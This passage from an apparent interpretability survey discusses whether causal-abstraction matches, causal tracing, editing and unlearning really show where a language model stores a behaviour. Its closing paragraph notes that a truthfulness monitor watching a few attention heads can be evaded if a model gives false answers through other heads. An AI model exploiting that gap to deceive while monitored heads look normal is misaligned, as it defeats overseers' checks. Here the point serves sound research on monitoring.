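A researcher can choose a φ that works like a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm has a variable v for whether two numbers are equal. Each activation vector belongs to only one input, so the researcher can define φ to put the value of v in one coordinate and a code for the whole input in the others. Swapping v between runs can then give a combination of coordinates that no input produces. For that combination, the researcher can define φ⁻¹ to return an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The swap then has the predicted effect only because the researcher has built the algorithm into φ.

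Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions, using reversible neural networks, and measured how often the patched network gave the same output as the algorithm on new pairs of inputs. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items show the same relation, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With rotations, agreement was much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would normally suggest where the network represents the comparisons. With the more flexible functions, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer, so this evidence about location disappeared. But for an algorithm that only copies the first item and does the rest in a single step, agreement stayed at about 50% even with these functions, probably because they were still not flexible enough.

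One experiment tested IOI in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, for whether the person giving the object is the first or second of the two people named. Models with random parameters matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every size, although they cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these models because it assumes that the network solves the task. With rotations, the largest model came close to a perfect match only late in training, roughly as its accuracy on the task improved.

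A method fails the check that Adebayo and colleagues used on saliency maps if it gives the same result for random parameters. The match also failed on test sentences with names that did not occur in training. Perfect agreement on new sentences with familiar names was therefore weak evidence that the functions had captured a general mechanism.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard still count such a match as an implementation, since it specifies which changes to the network would have the effects that the algorithm predicts. However, they don't think every implementation is a good explanation,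 because a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs.

For example, suppose a child can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results, we should expect success with arrows too. If the child instead uses a lookup table for shapes and faces, we have no reason to expect that success. This reply is consistent with the failure on new names, but anyone who makes it also concedes Sutter and colleagues' main point that passing an intervention test is not enough without some restriction on φ.

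### Finding a fact and editing it

Researchers often edit a component to confirm that it is responsible for a behaviour, and take the expected change in behaviour as evidence. Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of denoising that adds noise to the embedding of the subject (such as "Space Needle"), then restores the original activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits should work better in layers with larger tracing effects.

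Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. In layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

This comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The gain was largest when the edit had to restore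 the correct answer from the same noisy input that tracing uses.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact although only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing would then find where the model carries the fact, while editing would find where a change can alter the answer. Both results can be correct even if they point to different layers, so a successful edit does not confirm where the model carries the fact.

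Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. An earlier method uses probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and adds a fixed vector to each head's output, which makes the answers more truthful. The same kind of edit worked much less well on random heads, which seemed to be good evidence that truthfulness was located in the selected heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did as well as the 16 chosen by the probes, and as well as training the output matrices of all the heads.

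Even a single head could be enough to control truthfulness. Of 24 heads chosen at random, five each matched the results of training all the heads, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the same share held throughout the model, about 200 heads could each control truthfulness. An optimised edit shows what a researcher can make a component do, which is poor evidence of what the component normally does. Ablation is less open to this objection because it does not involve training a new signal to get the desired answer.

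Some ways of locating a fact may still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) edits the components that look up a fact instead of those found by tracing the output. It reports that these edits are more robust to changes in the question's format and to attempts to recover the fact by retraining the model.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested how much location matters by planting facts in known weights. They trained language models on personal details of invented people, split into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of most of the model's weights, and text about that group could change only those weights. They then tried to remove some of the details. In the model with 1 billion parameters, an unlearning method called SimNPO suppressed email addresses almost as well as a method given their true location. But SimNPO was barely better than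 chance at targeting the right weights, with an AUROC of 0.515 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.915 for the method given the location.

When Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details, some of the removed addresses reappeared, and the informed method leaked the fewest. SimNPO did as well as the informed method on phone numbers and driver's licences. The two methods also had different training objectives, so their results may differ for reasons other than location. The experiment is good evidence that a fact can be removed from the output without finding it, but weaker evidence that finding it makes the removal last.

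### Narrowing the answer

Researchers can deal with competing explanations by demanding more of a circuit or by claiming less for it. Here is what different requirements do in the four-unit network:

| Requirement | Sets that pass |
|---|---|
| Gives the full output alone | {B, C}, {B, C′}, {B, C, C′}, and each of these with A |
| Gives the full output alone, and is as small as possible | {B, C} and {B, C′} |
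| Gives the full output alone, and leaves no output when removed | {B, C, C′} and {A, B, C, C′} |
| All of the above, with size compared last | {B, C, C′} |

Requiring a set of components to be necessary as well as sufficient brings in backups such as C′, which have to be included if the goal is to remove a behaviour. The requirement has to apply to the set as a whole, and it makes the circuit larger and the search harder. It doesn't exclude passengers like A, since the entire network always passes.

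Preferring the smallest set removes passengers and makes the circuit easier to read. Without the necessity requirement, it also removes a backup, and here it leaves C and C′ tied. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. They also question whether a researcher should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node. Which set is smallest also depends on the choice of unit.

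A researcher can also fix the units and the permitted functions before the search, which prevents them from adding flexibility until their preferred algorithm fits. Allowing only rotations, for example, rules out lookup tables like those in Sutter and colleagues' proof. But a restriction can make the search miss a real mechanism. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, although they know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable this way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and recommend deciding case by case.

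A restriction doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. The 159 matches in the XOR network used only groups of neurons, without any rotation. Choosing SAE features as the unit doesn't determine which features to use, since SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn different ones. Testing on new kinds of input, such as unfamiliar names, can eliminate some of the remaining candidates, but only those that make different predictions about these inputs.

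The simplest response is to claim only that a set is sufficient. Eswar and colleagues do this for their refusal results because two attribution methods selected largely different rows with the same effect. They explicitly do not claim that either selection is necessary or unique. A sufficient set that works better than random rows is enough for editing a model or making it smaller.

Finding one set of components that passes the tests is not enough for monitoring. Wang and Veitch point out that checking a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads works only if those heads are unique, or at least necessary. Otherwise the model could start giving false answers through other heads while the monitored ones looked normal.
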